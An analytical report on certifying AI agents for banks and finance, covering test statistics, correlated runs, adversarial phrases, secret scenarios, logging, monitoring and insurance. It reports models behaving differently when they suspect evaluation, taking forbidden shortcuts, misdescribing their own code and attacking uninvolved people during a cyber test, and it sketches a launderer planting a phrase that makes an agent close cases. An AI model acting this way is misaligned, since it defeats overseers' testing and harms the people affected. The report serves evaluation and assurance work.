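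KPMG's certified agent, which interviews the firm's staff by voice and summarizes what they know, went through more than 900 technical tests. According to CFO Dive, a KPMG principal said the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. They covered invented facts, high-risk subjects, harmful content, hostile instructions and other scenarios. If there were ten types of risk with 90 tests each, the results would support a serious failure rate below about 3.3% for each type, compared with 0.33% if all 900 tests had looked for the same failure. A limit of 3.3% may be acceptable for an internal interviewing tool, but not for an agent that releases payments. The principal also said that certification doesn't eliminate risk.

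In a larger trial, Coval ran more than 5,000 simulations of a voice agent for consumer finance. Its partner LRQA, an assurance company that reviewed the agent's governance, reports a 100% pass rate on the measures critical for compliance and error rates of a few basis points (hundredths of a percent). The first result supports a failure rate below about 6 basis points. The second is harder to interpret. If Coval counted errors per simulation, one error in 5,000 runs is 2 basis points, but the true rate could be as high as 9 or 10. If it counted them per sentence, its sample was larger and the uncertainty smaller.

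### When the runs are not independent

The 3/n rule requires each run to be an independent draw from the situations the agent will meet. If 900 runs consist of 30 scenarios, each in 30 slightly different wordings, an agent that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the other 29 too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per scenario and ρ measures how closely their results agree. With ρ = 0.5, the 900 runs count as only about 58 independent runs, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.33% to about 5%.

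Small error rates add up over long tasks. If each of 50 steps has a 0.1% chance of going wrong, about 5% of tasks will contain an error. A tester who checked steps separately would find that 99.9% were correct, which overstates how reliable the agent is over a whole task. Richard and colleagues add that early errors can change the rest of the run, so even the per-step figures may not hold in a long task.

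Attackers break the assumption completely, because they don't choose their inputs at random. If one phrase in 10,000 makes the alert agent recommend closing a case, a test with 3,000 random phrases would miss all such phrases about 74% of the time. A launderer who found one could put it in every payment, and the agent would fail on nearly all of those payments.

A failure rate is therefore the wrong measure of resistance to attack. The Common Criteria uses a better one, based on the attacker's time, skill and equipment. An agent template could use the same measure and require, for example, that an expert team with 200 hours and a copy of the agent fail to make the agent move money. Assessors could still disagree about the team's skill, but a buyer would at least know how much effort had gone into the attack.

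### Tests that models recognize

Models can work out for themselves that they may be in a test, whereas a firewall behaves the same way in a laboratory as in an office unless somebody has programmed it to detect the difference. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests leading models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the research behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found some of these properties weakening faster than they had expected.

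In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). A model can consider this possibility and still act as it would in real use, so it matters more whether suspicion changes its behavior.

Anthropic's own audit suggests that awareness of being tested often affects a model's choices. A judge model connected this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites these figures and criticizes Anthropic for reporting neither the direction nor the size of the effect.

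Other evidence points in both directions:

- **Better behavior in tests.** peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task's prompt, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version it went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.
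- **Worse behavior in tests.** Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared safety tests with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI. (This is Joy Hsu, not the Michael Hsu of the ARP draft.) All six models did worse in the tests. Simply telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the true purpose of the test, or a false one, changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.
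- **Harm to real people.** During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulation. They found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated.

An assessor can't correct for this with a safety margin, because nobody knows in advance which way the error goes. More test runs don't help either. If an agent takes shortcuts 7% of the time in tests and 34% of the time at work, 10,000 extra test runs would only measure the 7% more precisely. This is a reason to lower the earlier 35% estimate that a supervisor will let a Level 3 profile survive a model update on automated tests alone.

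The most promising remedy is to compare test results with matched decisions from real work, as Hsu and Arnesen do. A bank could take closed alerts from its own files, change one fact in each, and mix them into the agent's ordinary queue, using software to block any consequences. The agent would find such a test hard to recognize because nearly everything in it is real.

### Should the tests be secret?

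The Common Criteria publishes its profile-based tests, though Patel says many first-time vendors don't know this. Publishing the tests does little harm when the requirement is a list, because a vendor that prepares for the cipher-suite test by making all the claimed suites work has met the requirement.

Because an agent's behavior is learned, a supplier can train its model on the published scenarios, and the model may then pass them without improving on similar cases. The benchmark flag's hidden, rotating scenarios guard against this, but Level 3 has no such protection. Its assessor repeats the bank's own tests, and the bank could tune its agent to those tests for months beforehand.

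Hidden tests also have drawbacks. A bank that fails one can't easily check whether the test was fair. The scenarios also become less secret with use, since a company that hosts a model may be able to see every prompt sent to it. If each assessment draws 200 scenarios at random from a pool of 1,000, a supplier whose model goes through ten assessments will have received about 89% of the pool. Hsu and colleagues accept that a benchmark needs constant upkeep, including new scenarios and an investigation of any unusual success.

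Keeping scenarios secret also doesn't prevent a model from recognizing a test, because it can identify a scenario it has never seen as a likely test. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the requirements, the scoring rules and all retired scenarios but keep current scenarios secret, so that banks could prepare for the kind of test without knowing the answers.

### Logs and tests that run overnight

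In some ways, agents are also easier to evaluate than firewalls. When a network device refuses a connection, the evaluator often can't show why, but an agent's log can record what the agent attempted and which rule stopped it. Hsu and colleagues' catalogue of controls includes a tamper-proof log of every tool call.

Good logs would weaken the forecast that lenient assessors will use easy scenarios and too few runs without being caught. A registry could count the runs, read the scenarios and rescore a sample without access to the bank's live systems. For now this exists only in a design, and logging is optional for banks, so a registry would have to require logs.

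Assessors should score what an agent did and treat its own account as a claim to check, because that account can be inaccurate. On most of peralice's other test tasks, Fable 5.2 seemed to have almost stopped cheating. peralice at first thought the remaining flagged runs were mistakes by the automatic grader, but a closer look showed that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code.

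Automated testing saves money and leaves little excuse for stopping after 50 runs. LRQA's pilot ran 5,000 simulations, which shows that large numbers are practical. Automation could also fill one of the gaps in E6, because software can test combinations that a laboratory would never get to. Twenty conditions, such as a missing record or a late analyst, form 190 pairs. Testing each pair 300 times takes 57,000 runs, which requires a lot of computing but few people. Automation would not solve the problems of near-identical scenarios, inventive attackers or models that recognize tests.

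### Watching agents at work

A bank can also monitor its own agents continuously. Richard and colleagues expect part of the evidence about agents to come from use, through monitoring, new baselines and gradual release, which would make deployment an ongoing decision.

The 3/n rule works better on real cases than in the laboratory, because it matters much less whether the model recognizes tests. If an experienced investigator reviews 300 randomly chosen cases from last month and finds no serious error, the error rate for that month was probably below 1%. If the investigator notices only half of the serious errors, that limit rises to 2%.

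Reviewers learn very little about attackers from a random sample of cases. If three customers in 10,000 try to manipulate the agent, a sample of 300 will probably contain none of them. A money launderer who succeeds also leaves a case that looks properly closed. Monitoring can therefore replace many tests of routine work, but very few tests that simulate attacks.

Some agent certificates already involve repeated checks. Cloud Security Alliance describes quarterly attack testing as part of AIUC-1. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a certified vendor, says that a certificate lasts 12 months if technical tests are repeated at least every three months. This is more testing than a Common Criteria certificate requires, but if a fault appeared at a random time, the next test would still be about 45 days away on average.

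Continuous monitoring would weaken the forecast that certificates lag behind the products they cover, and it would make real incidents much easier to study. The evidence that it works is mixed. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, and the institute's own results suggest that some useful signals are fading. These problems should affect narrow bank agents less than general ones, because software can block every attempt to move money without determining why the agent tried.

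### Insurers with money at stake

Insurers have an interest in strict tests and numerical limits. This could weaken the forecasts that early templates will omit thresholds some founding members would fail and that assessors will be lenient.

At least one AI insurance policy exists, covering the voice-AI company ElevenLabs for financial losses from invented facts, leaked data and unauthorized advice, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). AIUC scores applicants with technical tests and simulated attacks. Its co-founder Rune Kvist argues that an outsider who sees many companies can judge these risks better than one company's security chief. That is plausible. Common Criteria laboratories also saw many companies, but they had no losses to learn from.

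Insurers will need years to collect enough loss data to price policies, however. If 300 insured agents went a full year without a claim, the annual claim rate could still be as high as 1%. The fair annual premium for covering a $5 million loss could then be anywhere from almost nothing to $50,000. Until then, insurers will have to base prices largely on the same tests whose value is in doubt.

A faulty model update may also lead to claims on many insured agents at once. An insurer can respond by making its tests stricter or by excluding such events from the policy. Exclusions are cheaper, but they would leave the customer with the same problem as a narrow evaluation boundary. Public data on claims, exclusions and the share of each loss that AIUC bears would show whether insurance is making the tests stricter.

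### Do the designers know the record?

Forecasts based on history are less reliable when the people involved know that history. Hsu and colleagues cite the Common Criteria only as a precedent for graded assurance, but several of their rules, such as those on the headline level and the invalidation list, address problems the Common Criteria had. These rules weaken the forecasts about misleading levels and outdated certificates more than the other forecasts.

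Knowing the record may not be enough to avoid repeating it. Patel notes that complaints about slow evaluations, high costs and unrealistic configurations have recurred over forty years and three assurance regimes, and suspects that they come from this form of certification itself. The governments that created the Common Criteria knew how slow Orange Book evaluations had been, but their own evaluations were slow too.

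The unsettled parts of the ARP will be a better test of what its designers have learned. A bank can easily accept a rule about how to calculate the headline level. It would find it much harder to let someone else choose its assessor, or to accept a minimum score for resisting manipulation that its own agent might fail. If the first final version of the Level 3 rules includes both requirements, the forecast probabilities of lenient assessors and weak templates should be lowered substantially.
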